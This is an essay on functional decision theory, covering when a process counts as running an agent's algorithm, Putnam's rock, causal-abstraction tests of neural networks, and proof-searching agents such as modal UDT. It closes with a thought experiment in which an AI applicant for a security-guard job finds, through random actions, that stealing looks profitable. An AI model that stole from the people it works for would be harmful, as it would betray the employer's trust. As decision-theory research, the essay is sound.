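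A reader of the essay replied that FDT needn't switch. The process still comes before the agent's decision, and the other person only reads it, so setting the agent's output to "both" changes neither the process nor what the other person sees. This seems correct, and the covariation test gives the same result, because neither a lesion nor a person who reads it responds to the agent's algorithm.

MacAskill's second version is harder to answer. In it, the simple process becomes more complicated, one small physical change at a time, until it is a full predictor who simulates the agent. FDT recommends taking both boxes at the start of the series and one box at the end, so some small change in between must reverse its recommendation.

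Demski and several others replied that a small change can switch the advice of any theory that picks the best option. If one of two hotels slowly raises its price, a guest who cares only about price will eventually switch to the other. CDT's advice also switches when a small change in the bias of a coin alters which of two causal structures is more likely. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* readily accepts the charge and says that the advice can switch more than once.

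When the shift is near the threshold of 0.001, the choice hardly matters. The agent should take both boxes if the shift is 0.0009 and one box if it is 0.0011, but the wrong choice costs only $100 on average either way. Although the advice switches abruptly at the threshold, the value of following it changes gradually, just as the guest loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong hotel when the prices are nearly equal.

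The hotel reply doesn't fully answer MacAskill's worry, though. If a process can only pass or fail the covariation test, then somewhere in his series a tiny physical change turns a process that fails into one that passes. For a reliable predictor, the advantage of taking one box would then jump from −$1,000 to nearly $999,000. Hotel prices don't jump like this. An agent who is unsure where the line is can spread its probability over the series so that its estimates change gradually, but the line itself would still be sharp.

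### Covariation by degree

A natural alternative is to let covariation come in degrees. The degree could be F₁ − F₀, which is how much the agent's output changes the probability of a process's behaviour. A predictor who goes by the lesion scores 0, one who matches the share of Scots scores 0.1 because of the fairy tale, and a perfect simulation scores 1. In MacAskill's series, the score could rise a little at each step, without a sudden jump.

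This also improves some of the advice. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* places a perceptive human between the nationality predictor and the simulator, and says the agent should usually take both boxes when facing her because gut instinct is limited. But if her instinct responds to the agent's decision at all, it probably does so by more than one part in a thousand. A 2% shift would be worth $20,000 to the agent, who gives up $1,000 by taking only one box.

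In a discussion under his 2018 post, Schwarz, a critic of FDT, described a case in which partial links between agents seem to matter. Three pilots steer a plane by majority vote. They "needn't be clones", but they draw their conclusions from the same data. Cosmic rays occasionally affect a pilot, and an affected pilot would do damage at the destination. Each pilot's vote makes a difference only if the other two disagree, and they will disagree only if something is wrong with one of them, so CDT seems to recommend voting to divert. If all three vote that way, even a healthy crew never arrives. Schwarz found this perplexing because intuitively they should vote to go on.

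Suppose that a needless diversion costs $50,000, that an affected pilot would do $5 million of damage, and that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one of the other two is affected and votes to go on. Voting to go on then risks $500 on average. Let d be the probability that the healthy pilots' votes would follow this one's. If they would otherwise divert, voting to go on saves about d × $50,000 on average, so the pilot should do it if d is above roughly 0.01. Pilots with the same training and instruments could easily be that similar, and nobody has to decide whether they run the same algorithm.

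Degrees are less helpful for deciding who counts as an instance. If the cut-off were the 0.001 from Newcomb's problem, who counts would depend on the money in the boxes. If box A held $200,000, the agent would need a shift of more than 0.2 before it took one box, and the fairy tale's 0.1 would no longer be enough, even though the tale's readers would be the same people reasoning in the same way. Any other cut-off would bring back the sharp line that degrees were supposed to remove.

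Calling the predictor one-tenth of an instance would avoid drawing a line, but it would give very different predictors the same score. A predictor who simulates the agent perfectly 10% of the time, and otherwise ignores it, also scores 0.1, even though she runs the whole algorithm on those occasions and the predictor who goes by nationality never runs any of it.

The score can also change without any change in the link. Suppose the predictor draws a number from 1 to 100 and fills the box if the number is no higher than the percentage of Scots who take one box. If the readers' choice moves that percentage from 60 to 70, the forecast would have been different only if she drew from 61 to 70. An agent who doesn't know the number gives her a score of 0.1. Someone who saw her draw 65 would give her 1, and someone who saw her draw 30 would give her 0.

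## A rock and a national economy

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary rock runs every algorithm of a certain simple kind. If he was right, and if whatever runs an agent's algorithm changes with the algorithm's output, then an agent in Newcomb's problem has to consider how its choice affects rocks. The covariation test would then be trivial, because nearly every physical process, including those in the table under the predictor's computer, would pass it for nearly every algorithm.

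### Putnam's rock

Putnam's argument is about finite-state automata, machines with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives each state a successor. A crude decision-maker, for example, could have three states: reading a problem, comparing the options, and announcing "one box". It then starts again on the next problem.

Now put a rock on the ground at noon. Putnam assumes that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from natural clocks keep altering it slightly. So each minute of the rock's afternoon can have its own label, and we can pair the labels with the automaton's states:

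| Time | Rock's physical state | Automaton's state |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | r1 | Read |
| 12:01 | r2 | Compare |
| 12:02 | r3 | One box |
| 12:03 | r4 | Read |
| 12:04 | r5 | Compare |
| 12:05 | r6 | One box |

If "Read" means "r1 or r4", "Compare" means "r2 or r5" and "One box" means "r3 or r6", the rock follows the automaton's rule for six minutes. We used only the fact that the rock's states differ. If we replace "One box" with "Both", the same rock runs an automaton that takes both boxes.

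Putnam's own example had two states and lasted seven minutes. He used it to argue against functionalism, the view that having a mind means running the right program. If a rock runs every program, functionalism implies that rocks have minds.

The argument relies on a very permissive account of what it takes to run a computation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls the simple mapping account. On this account, a system performs a computation if we can map its physical states to the computation's states so that each state the system actually enters is followed by one that maps to the computation's next step, regardless of what would have happened in other states.

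### What the rock would have done

The best-known reply is by the philosopher David Chalmers. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), he argues that whether a system runs an automaton also depends on what the system *would* do under other conditions, and he finds two faults in Putnam's rock example.

One problem is that the rock's changes aren't reliable. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock might have been in some unlabelled state at 12:02. Putnam argued that an all-knowing being could deduce the rock's later states from its present state and the conditions around it. But the being would also need to know the later conditions, and Chalmers objects that this is hardly better than knowing the rock's later states.

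The other fault is that the table leaves out states that never come up. Suppose the automaton has a fourth state, "Both", which is also followed by "Read". Nothing in the table corresponds to "Both", so there is no fact about what the rock would do in it. The rock matches only a trace, the series of states that the automaton goes through on one run.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered Chalmers by defending the claim that every open system implements the trace of an automaton over a finite time. This claim is weaker than Putnam's, but it may be enough to cause problems for theories of the mind. An agent in Newcomb's problem needs more than a trace, because it wants to know what the forecast would have been if it had chosen differently.

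Chalmers concedes that a slightly better rock would meet his requirement. It needs a clock, a part that goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays wherever somebody sets it. Marks on the rock could serve as the dial. We can then fill in the missing state:

| Clock | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tick 1 | Read | Both |
| Tick 2 | Compare | Read |
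| Tick 3 | One box | Compare |
| Tick 4 | Read | One box |

The dial is actually at 1, so the rock is never in a state we call "Both". But if it were, it would go on to a state we call "Read", and the same is true of every other step. With more dial positions, this works for any automaton that takes no inputs, provided the clock never runs out of new states. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since anything with a mind can respond to what happens to it.

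Adding inputs is of limited help. Chalmers shows that a system implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour as its own if it has a dial and a memory that enters a different state for every possible series of inputs. For example, suppose one machine outputs 0 for any number, and another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. If we give the first machine a dial and a log of its inputs, it also implements the second. By the same argument, two people who behave alike would run the same automata if each carried a video camera and a dial.

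This result is awkward for anyone who thinks of an algorithm as a series of steps. It is less awkward for FDT's defenders, who mostly talk about functions, because the lazy machine must give the right output for every input. If the predictor had such a machine for the agent's function, few of them would object that it skipped the steps.

Chalmers's eventual solution is to split each state into several components. Each component must occupy its own region of the physical system, and the automaton's rule must hold for every combination of their values. A system could still meet these conditions spuriously, but only if each component recorded the previous values of all the others. A system with three components would triple in size at every step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size, too large to fit in the universe. Chalmers still considers it a flaw that his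 definition would count such a system as an implementation if one existed.

Other philosophers restrict which mappings count, for instance by preferring simple ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson and Piccinini (2024) require that someone who knows the exact physical state can infer no more about the course of the computation than someone who knows only the computational state. Putnam's table fails this requirement, because anyone who knows that the rock is in r4 knows that it is starting its second round, which they couldn't infer from "Read" alone.

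### Changing a state and changing a fact

Chalmers's requirement and the covariation test both concern what a process would do if something were different. Chalmers varies a physical state or an input while keeping the algorithm the same, whereas the covariation test varies a mathematical fact, the algorithm's output on a fixed input.

A process can therefore meet Chalmers's requirement for simple automata and still fail the covariation test, as the rock with its clock and dial does. Suppose that the third state in the table is whatever the agent's decision function outputs in Newcomb's problem, instead of being stipulated, and that finding this output takes a long calculation. Somebody does the calculation, gets "one box", and pairs that answer with the rock's third tick. If the function had output "both", the person would have written "both" in the table, but the clock would have ticked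 exactly as before. So the person who wrote the table passes the covariation test, and the rock does not.

The test seems to exclude even the improved rock without any rules about components or mappings, which is a real advantage. But it does so only if we describe behaviour in physical terms. Someone could insist that the rock would have behaved differently, because its third state would have stood for "both" instead of "one box". In that sense, a woman in Leeds changes when her sister in Sydney has a baby, because she becomes an aunt, even if nothing happens in Leeds. If changes of this kind count as behaviour, everything passes the test.

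### An economy that happens to match

MacAskill raises a similar problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He says that the best reply FDT's defenders could give to his foreign calculator example is a convincing account of when two processes run the same algorithm. But almost all such accounts imply that very many processes run very many algorithms at once. Suppose that the process underlying some part of the US economy happens to be isomorphic to FDT's algorithm. He argues that an agent who supposes that its algorithm has a different output must then suppose a different economy too. This would probably change how good the outcome is, in a way clearly irrelevant to the agent's choice.

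The effect on the economy could easily dominate the choice. Suppose the agent cares about everyone's money as much as its own, the predictor is perfect, and a recession would cost $300 billion. If the recession is linked to taking one box, the agent should take both boxes if it gives this link a probability of more than about 1 in 300,000. On another reading of the same economic figures, the recession is linked to taking both. An agent with no reason to prefer either reading could give them equal weight, and the two effects would cancel out. But it would be better to have a reason to ignore the economy altogether.

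*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* gives a practical reason why an agent may reasonably leave the economy out of its calculations. An agent following that theory looks only for isomorphisms it can exploit, so it has to understand how a change in its own rule would affect the world. The essay's author knows of no plausible isomorphism of this kind between a brain and the US economy. This doesn't settle whether a matching economy would change if the agent's output did.

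A defender of the covariation test can say that the economy wouldn't change if the algorithm's output were different, because the match between them is an accident, as when two calculators both happen to be pink. Suppose an agent has faced ten problems with two options each and recorded its answers as ones and zeros, and a government publishes 5,000 economic series that each rise or fall at random every quarter. If a rise counts as a one and a fall as a zero, the chance that a given series matches all ten answers is 1 in 1,024. We should therefore expect about five matches, and about five more with rises and falls swapped. None of these series depends on the agent, and about half of them will stop matching when it faces an eleventh problem.

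MacAskill's conditional point is correct, though. If running an algorithm means only matching it, those series are instances, and FDT's defenders hold that all instances vary together. They can't accept the matching account and also claim that the economy wouldn't change if the agent's output did. The covariation test avoids this conflict because it counts a series as an instance only if the series would change with the agent's output, however well it matches.

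But a defender can't dismiss the economy just because nobody designed it to match. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, human and alien calculators agree although neither civilisation knew of the other. Suppose economists discovered that whenever a central bank encoded a decision problem in its interest rates, the next quarter's unemployment figures encoded the agent's answer, and that this worked for every problem they tried. The economy would then be a working computer. The agent would have as much reason to expect the unemployment figures to change with its output as to expect the predictor's computer to do so. If the agent cared about unemployment, this effect would now be relevant to its choice.

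The two sides are partly talking about different economies. An economy that would match the algorithm on any input probably should change if the algorithm's output were different, but one that only matches a record of past answers shouldn't. MacAskill's phrase "just happened to be isomorphic" could describe either.

### What has to break

This way of dividing the cases assumes that the predictor's computer would change with the agent's output. Physics makes that hard to justify. The laws of nature and the initial state of the universe already determine where every atom of the rock is at 12:03. They determine the states of the predictor's computer and the agent's brain just as fully, so nothing is left for the output of a function to determine. Quantum randomness doesn't change this, because random events don't depend on the output of a function either.

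Suppose the agent's function outputs "one box", and physics ensures that the agent's brain does the same. To suppose that the function outputs "both", we have to give something up. There are several candidates:

| What we give up | What changes | What passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| The assumption that brains and computers follow the function | Nothing physical | Nothing, not even the agent |
| The laws of physics, briefly, in the agent's brain | The agent's act | The agent and the effects of its act |
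| The laws of physics, briefly, in the brain and in the predictor's computer | The act and the forecast | The agent, the computer and their effects |
| The initial state of the universe | Possibly every atom | Possibly everything, including the rock |
| Arithmetic | The laws of physics everywhere | Everything, if anything is left |

The first option keeps physics intact but makes the test useless, because no process would be an instance of any algorithm unless its behaviour needed no explanation. MacAskill thinks the last option is the most plausible way to imagine a world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. If one sum were different, either mathematics as a whole would be different or every mathematical statement would be true. Since the laws of nature depend on mathematics, he expects such a world to have no atoms or electrons, and nothing of value. An agent that imagined this world whenever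 it considered an alternative to its actual choice would have a very strong reason to keep that choice, whatever it was.

Changing the initial state would change the wrong thing, although the option is more tempting because the universe could have started differently. A brain with another history might receive another input or run another function, but the original function would still output "one box" on the original input. The change would also be hard to confine to the brain. If the laws of physics work equally well in reverse, a brain that is different now must have had a different past at every earlier moment, and some of that difference will probably have reached the rock. The rock would then pass the test if a few displaced atoms count as different behaviour.

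CDT also requires a small violation of physical law, because it has agents suppose that they reached for the other box while everything before that moment stayed the same. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their diagnosis of CDT's flaw "Impossible Interventions". But CDT needs only one violation, and its location is clear because the theory is about the agent's act, whereas FDT needs a violation in every process that runs the agent's function. The third row of the table gives the answer FDT's defenders want, but the circularity objection applies again, because whoever fills in the row must already know that the computer belongs there and the rock doesn't.

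A defender can reply that an agent never works from the complete physics. Imagine an observer who has a full physical description of the rock and of the predictor's computer, but hasn't worked out what either will do. If she learns that the agent's function outputs "both", she will change her mind about what the computer will forecast, but not about what the rock will do. This gives her a reason to put a break in the computer and not in the rock, and she doesn't need a list of instances to see it. Yudkowsky's example of calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune works the same way. I think this is the best available answer, but it works only until she finishes her calculations, because after that, learning the function's output wouldn't change any of her expectations.

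### Intervening on a neural network

AI researchers have recently tested what happens when people can carry out the interventions that Chalmers's requirement describes. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, called neurons, in successive layers. Its numerical settings come from training, so its makers often don't know what algorithm it uses. But they can stop it partway through a calculation, overwrite some of its internal numbers, and see how its answer changes.

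Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use such interventions to define implementation. Let L be the physical system, described as a causal model, and H the algorithm. Let i be an intervention on the system, ω a translation of interventions on the system into interventions on the algorithm, and τ a translation of the system's states into the algorithm's. The core condition is that, for every intervention i that ω translates,

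τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

In other words, if we intervene on the system and then translate the result, we must get the same answer as if we had translated the intervention and then run the algorithm. The full definition lets us reversibly transform the system's variables before grouping them into larger ones that correspond to the algorithm's.

The main example is a task with two pairs of pictures, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second, and compares the results. Researchers had trained a network on this task and failed to find the algorithm in any separate groups of neurons. They found it after rotating the coordinates used to describe a layer's activity, which is a fairly modest translation.

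Less modest translations give stranger results. Suppose a circuit stores whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is, but not whether the second pair matches. The two stored values determine the missing one, so a suitable translation turns this circuit into the obvious algorithm. To make the circuit act as if the first pair matched, an experimenter has to set one component and rewire another. Geiger and colleagues recognise that many people will deny that this circuit runs the algorithm. They accept that it does in a minimal sense, and say that this description may be a poor explanation of how the circuit works.

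### Every algorithm in every network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. If the translation can be any reversible function within each layer, then any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same internal state at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
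3. At every layer, each possible answer has some internal state that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task, so that it gives the same answers as the algorithm.

The theorem covers interventions that use values the network or algorithm could reach from actual inputs, including values that arise after earlier interventions. Researchers normally use interventions of this kind.

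The result looks a lot like Chalmers's from 1996, because a layer with a different state for every input is an input memory, and the fifth assumption requires the right input-output behaviour. Chalmers hoped to avoid triviality by giving each component its own physical region, and warned that his account would collapse without this. The theorem's translations can mix all the neurons in a layer, which removes that protection. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as a stronger version of the old triviality arguments.

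Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such translations in practice, and measured their success by swapping values between texts. In one example, a language model is given a text in which two friends, Juana and Kristi, come across a mango in a bar. The text breaks off after "Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names, which determines who receives the mango. The experimenters translate the model's internal state, replace the part that is supposed to hold this variable with its value from another text, and translate back. If the names in the other text are in the opposite order, the model should now continue with "Kristi". The score is the share of swaps after which the model's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

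They compared translations of different power on this task and on a version of the matching-pairs task:

| Network | Can it do the task? | Translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small network trained on pairs** | Yes, over 99% accurate | Linear | Much lower in the third layer than earlier |
| **Small network trained on pairs** | Yes, over 99% accurate | Non-linear | Nearly perfect in every layer |
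| **Small network with random settings** | No | Non-linear | Over 80% |
| **Language models with random settings** | No | Non-linear | 100% |
| **Largest language model, fully trained** | Yes | Linear | Close to perfect |

The non-linear results in the table for pairs cover algorithms that check whether one or both pairs match. A third algorithm, which copies the first picture and works out the answer in one step, scored around 50% with every translation, about the same as guessing. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their translating network was too small. Geiger and colleagues cite the experiments as showing that the required interventions "could not even be learned", but only the third algorithm's results fit that description.

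The theorem doesn't predict the random networks' high scores, because those networks don't satisfy the fifth assumption. The language models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and the two smallest sizes never learned the mango task, even after full training. The largest began to learn it only around training step 3,000, yet the most powerful translation scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. The translation, which the experimenters had trained to produce high scores, probably did most of the computation itself, as the person who wrote the rock's table did. It is hard to believe that a model with random settings was running the algorithm all along.

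Testing translations on new cases may help. When Sutter and colleagues tested a translation on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in its training, the score was low, much as the economic series stop matching on the eleventh problem. Geiger and colleagues argue that a good account of what a system computes should help predict what it does with unfamiliar inputs. But neither paper turns this into a rule for which translations to allow. Allowing only linear ones avoids the theorem, but could miss information that a network stores in another form. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and see no principled way to balance a translation's accuracy against its complexity.

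### What the theorem means for FDT

A requirement about interventions is therefore not enough to prevent triviality. Chalmers was right that Putnam's rock fails once we ask what it would do in other states. But if we can choose any translation after seeing how a system works, a rich enough system can pass, even when experimenters have really intervened and recorded the results.

The theorem does not show that the covariation test is trivial as well. The experimenters change numbers inside a machine and run it again, but they keep the algorithm's rules the same. The covariation test instead supposes that the algorithm has a different output on the same input, with no intervention. For example, suppose a predictor's network meets all five assumptions for an agent's decision function, and that the function had output "both" instead of "one box". If the network's answer stayed the same, it would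 no longer solve the task, and the theorem would no longer apply. If its answer changed too, the theorem would still apply. The theorem is compatible with either outcome, but the result of the covariation test depends on which one would happen.

The result matters more to someone who decides where to draw FDT's arrows by first finding what implements the agent's function. If any translation is allowed, they might draw an arrow to an untrained language model. Suppose a predictor uses such a model for her forecast, and an agent takes one box because the model scored 100%. The model's actual forecast doesn't depend on how the agent decides, so the agent gives up $1,000 for nothing.

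## An agent that can prove what it will do

Someone who hasn't finished a calculation can still work out what would follow from each possible answer, and a computer can do the same by searching for proofs. In *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, Slepnev (2010) built a decision-making program on this idea. The program, agent(), sits inside a larger program, world(), which returns the agent's payoff. The agent has the source code of both programs and searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements like "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000". It then takes the action with the highest proven payoff.

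Slepnev wanted a way to choose, but the same idea gives the covariation test an exact meaning. Take a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Let A be the agent's output and W the behaviour of some process, described as a program. Then W depends on A if, for each output *a* the agent might have, S proves

A = *a* → W = w(*a*)

and w(*a*) isn't the same for every *a*. The arrow is the "if ... then" of ordinary logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Nobody has to imagine different arithmetic, because either the proofs exist or they don't.

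### Finding a copy

Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, applied the method to a version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor runs a program called agent2(), which computes the same output as agent() but need not resemble it in any other way. The agent can reason as follows:

1. S proves that agent2() = agent(), much as one can prove that bubble sort and quicksort agree.
2. If agent() outputs "one box", so does agent2(). The predictor fills box B, and the payoff is $1,000,000.
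3. If agent() outputs "both", so does agent2(). Box B is empty, and the payoff is $1,000.

So the agent takes one box, and the predictor's program passes the test, even though nobody told the agent where its copy was. In Nesov's words, the agent starts out "nowhere and everywhere" and has to work out what it controls.

Nesov thought that telling the agent where its action enters the world program could even do harm. Suppose world() receives the agent's action as an explicit input, while the predictor still runs agent2(). An agent that looks only at the input will treat the contents of box B as fixed and take both boxes. Nesov's remedy is to put the agent's code back into the world program, ignore where the two were separated, and find all the dependencies from scratch.

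Proof search is the best answer so far to the circularity objection, because it starts from source code and axioms, not from a graph that somebody has already drawn. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make the same comparison in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. Whoever draws a graph has to recognise the agent's algorithm even when it is written in a different programming language or deliberately obscured. With a proof search, finding the copies is part of finding the proof.

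But someone still has to describe the predictor as a program, and people don't have source code. The method also finds everything that follows from the output, including the money in box B, so it doesn't separate instances from effects.

### Five dollars or ten

A more serious flaw appears in an absurdly easy choice. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and all it cares about is money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write this as two programs. The universe program, U, returns the value of the bill that the agent takes. The agent program, A, spends a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form

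(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The real payoffs are x = 5 and y = 10, so we would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. In fact, if the search goes on long enough, the agent always takes the $5.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. In other words, a system can vouch for its own proofs only in the case of statements that it proves anyway. Let P be the statement

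(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)

The argument then goes:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. The universe returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so "A = 10" is false. An implication with a false first part is true whatever its second part says, so the second half of P is true as well.
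5. So if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the source code, so the system can prove it.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent makes no logical error. It has proved that if it takes the $10 it gets nothing, and this is true only because it doesn't take the $10. More thinking won't help, and the agent won't learn from experience because it never tries the $10.

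Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making $10 the default and $5 the response to a proof. A fairer agent would search for proofs about both payoffs, starting with the shortest, and take the bill with the higher proven payoff. In this universe it would take the $10, because the real payoffs have very short proofs. But if somebody rewrites the universe as an equivalent program that is harder to predict, proofs of the real payoffs get longer. The bad proof, which uses Löb's theorem, hardly changes, so the agent may find it first.

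Benson-Tilsen (2014) points out in *UDT with Known Search Order* that the argument also requires the agent to know something about the order of its own search. In his version, the agent records the first payoff it can prove for each bill. To conclude that it would act on a proof that the $10 yields nothing, it must know that it would find this proof before the proof that the $10 yields $10.

### Everything passes

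The same flaw ruins the provability reading of the test. Suppose S has proved that the agent takes the $5, and consider the pink calculator in Tokyo, which has nothing to do with the agent:

| S proves that | Because |
|---|---|
| **If the agent takes the $5, the calculator is pink** | The calculator is pink |
| **If the agent takes the $10, the calculator is green** | The agent doesn't take the $10 |
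| **If the agent takes the $10, the calculator is pink** | Either of these reasons |

The first two lines imply that the calculator's colour changes with the agent's output, so the calculator passes. The first and third imply that its colour stays the same. We would get the same two results for anything else in Tokyo, because once S refutes an output, any statement follows from that output, which logicians call explosion.

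This problem can arise without Löb's theorem. S can prove the output of any program that eventually stops by writing out the whole run, step by step. This includes any agent that reaches a decision on an ordinary computer. S can therefore refute all the agent's other outputs, and if there is no limit on the length of proofs, every process passes the test. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, observes that in a deterministic universe it is true that a different action "would have caused Santa to appear". If the universe is computable, this is also provable.

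A limit on proof length can keep such proofs out if the limit is set correctly. Slepnev called the limit in earlier versions a "magic constant" because nothing in the universe program determines it. A reader proposed dismissing an implication as silly if the easiest way to prove it is to refute its first part. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by tweaking the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. It would be odd if such tweaks could determine whether a predictor is running somebody's algorithm.

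### Playing chicken

Another repair is to prevent S from proving that the agent won't take a particular action. In Slepnev's 2011 model, which he developed with Nesov, the agent first checks whether S contains such a proof for any action. If so, the agent immediately takes that action, a step known as "playing chicken with the universe". If not, it finds a payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff. To learn whether a proof exists, the agent consults a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop.

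In Newcomb's problem, S can prove from the universe's code alone that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. Suppose S also proved that taking one box pays $42. One choice can't pay two amounts, so S would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. The agent would then take one box, and S would have proved something false. So if S proves only truths, it proves exactly one payoff for each choice.

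The argument works for other processes too. S proves that the Tokyo calculator is pink whatever the agent does. If S also proved that the calculator is green if the agent takes both boxes, it would have refuted taking both boxes, which the chicken rule prevents. So the calculator correctly fails the test, while a program that provably matches the agent passes. S also can't refute the agent's options by writing out the run, because the run includes oracle answers that S can't reproduce.

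Benson-Tilsen proved that, in a simple model, only playing chicken guarantees the best choice whatever the payoffs are. His agent has no separate chicken rule, but it searches through the possible payoffs for each action in some order. If it first checks whether the $5 bill yields $5 and whether the $10 bill yields $0, his theorem implies that it takes the $5. If it instead first checks whether each bill yields the highest possible payoff, it takes the $10. The second order works because if S refuted an action, the agent could prove that the action pays the maximum and would then take it. Searching in this order amounts to playing chicken, and no other order guarantees the best action.

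An agent can also do this without an oracle. In *A model of UDT without proof limits*, the agent first finds an implication for each action and notes the length L of the longest proof. It then looks for refutations of its own actions among proofs up to a much greater length, such as 10^L. Two contradictory implications usually combine into a refutation only a little longer than their own proofs, so this search would find that refutation. S can still prove what the agent does, but the proof is too long for the agent to find before it acts.

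Oddly, the repair also seems to make the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge. Benson-Tilsen thought it unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule.

It also protects only agents that follow it. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low" in a game where "High" scores 3, "Med" scores 2 and "Low" scores 1. Someone outside the game who uses a proof search to find the program's best option can prove that the program never outputs "Med". They can therefore also prove that "Med" would score 3, and they may recommend it. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a program this simple is an agent at all, or more like a rock with "Low" written on it.

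This matters to anyone who might want to know whether a predictor runs a given algorithm. One reader of Slepnev's 2011 post thought of replacing every occurrence of the agent with an equivalent program that S can't understand, which would leave the options open again. But the reader soon realized that anyone who could find every occurrence would have "already solved the problem".

### Modal updateless decision theory

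Provability logic, a branch of mathematical logic, has a symbol □ for "S proves" and a symbol ◇ for "S does not refute". The two are related by

◇P = not □(not P)

*From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to translate an agent and its universe into formulas of this logic. The formulas refer to each other, but a fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution as long as the agent's formula refers to the agent's own actions only inside a □. We can then calculate what the agent does without running it.

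Modal updateless decision theory (modal UDT) is a rule for agents of this kind. The agent considers outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. Because the agent starts with the best outcome, S can't refute any of its options, for the same reason as in Benson-Tilsen's model. Every option is therefore possible in the sense of ◇, even though the agent is deterministic and will take only one. In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski mentioned modal UDT as a toy model that gives FDT a well-defined set of possible worlds.

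The test then has a literal meaning. A world in which the output is "both" is any consistent way of settling the questions S leaves open that includes the output being "both". A process passes if it behaves differently in these worlds than in worlds where the output is "one box".

The agent decides by what is provable in a formal system S, so in a world where it decides differently, different things are provable. Some of these worlds will contain a proof in S that doesn't really exist. This causes trouble in a puzzle called Troll Bridge. An agent gains $10 by crossing a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and S is inconsistent. S is consistent, so the agent should cross. Now suppose S proves that if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up. To cross anyway, the agent would have had to prove that if it crosses, the bridge doesn't blow up. S would then prove both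 that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so S would be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. S can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem S proves the statement, and the agent doesn't cross, even though the bridge would have been safe.

If its axioms are strong enough, modal UDT gets the best available payoff on every problem in which S can prove that the payoff depends only on the agent's action. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that a sufficiently strong axiom of consistency is all it needs, and that the result also holds for a version that plays chicken.

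The guarantee doesn't extend to predictors who use proofs themselves. Suppose the predictor fills box B if and only if she can prove in S that the agent will take only that box. Such a proof would rule out taking both boxes, and the modal agent is designed so that S can't rule out any of its options. The predictor therefore finds no proof and leaves box B empty, so the agent gets at most $1,000. A program that always takes only box B gets $1,000,000, because the predictor can easily prove what it will do.

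### Probabilities in place of proofs

Agents in the real world rarely have proofs about anything, so it is natural to use probabilities instead. The agent could ask how likely the predictor is to forecast "both" given that its own output is "both". The usual formula for a conditional probability is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If the agent is certain that A is false, this is zero divided by zero. The logical inductors that *Operationalizing FDT* uses can postpone the problem for as long as they leave the output uncertain. They also largely resolve an objection MacAskill mentioned, that no probability function could do what FDT needs because probability functions assign probability 1 to every logical truth. But they still provide the kind of conditionals EDT uses, as Demski granted in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, so the lesion in the smoking case could pass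 the test again.

Demski and Garrabrant describe what can go wrong even when every probability is above zero. Suppose an agent is confident that it will take the left path, and believes that only a cosmic ray striking its circuits could send it right. It reasons that if it went right, it would probably be damaged and about to do other foolish things, so it keeps going left, however good the right path is. By the covariation test, the cosmic ray would count as an instance of the agent's algorithm, because the ray would have struck had the algorithm's output been different.

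The agent could instead force itself to take each action occasionally at random and see what happens. This works only if it can't tell beforehand when its action will be random. Otherwise it may treat the random actions as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Even then, the agent learns only what follows from acting out of character. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal. A random theft may go unforeseen or unpunished, so the experiment makes stealing look profitable. But the interviewer's decision depends on how the agent ordinarily behaves, so an agent that routinely stole would not get the job, and the experiment would not reveal this.

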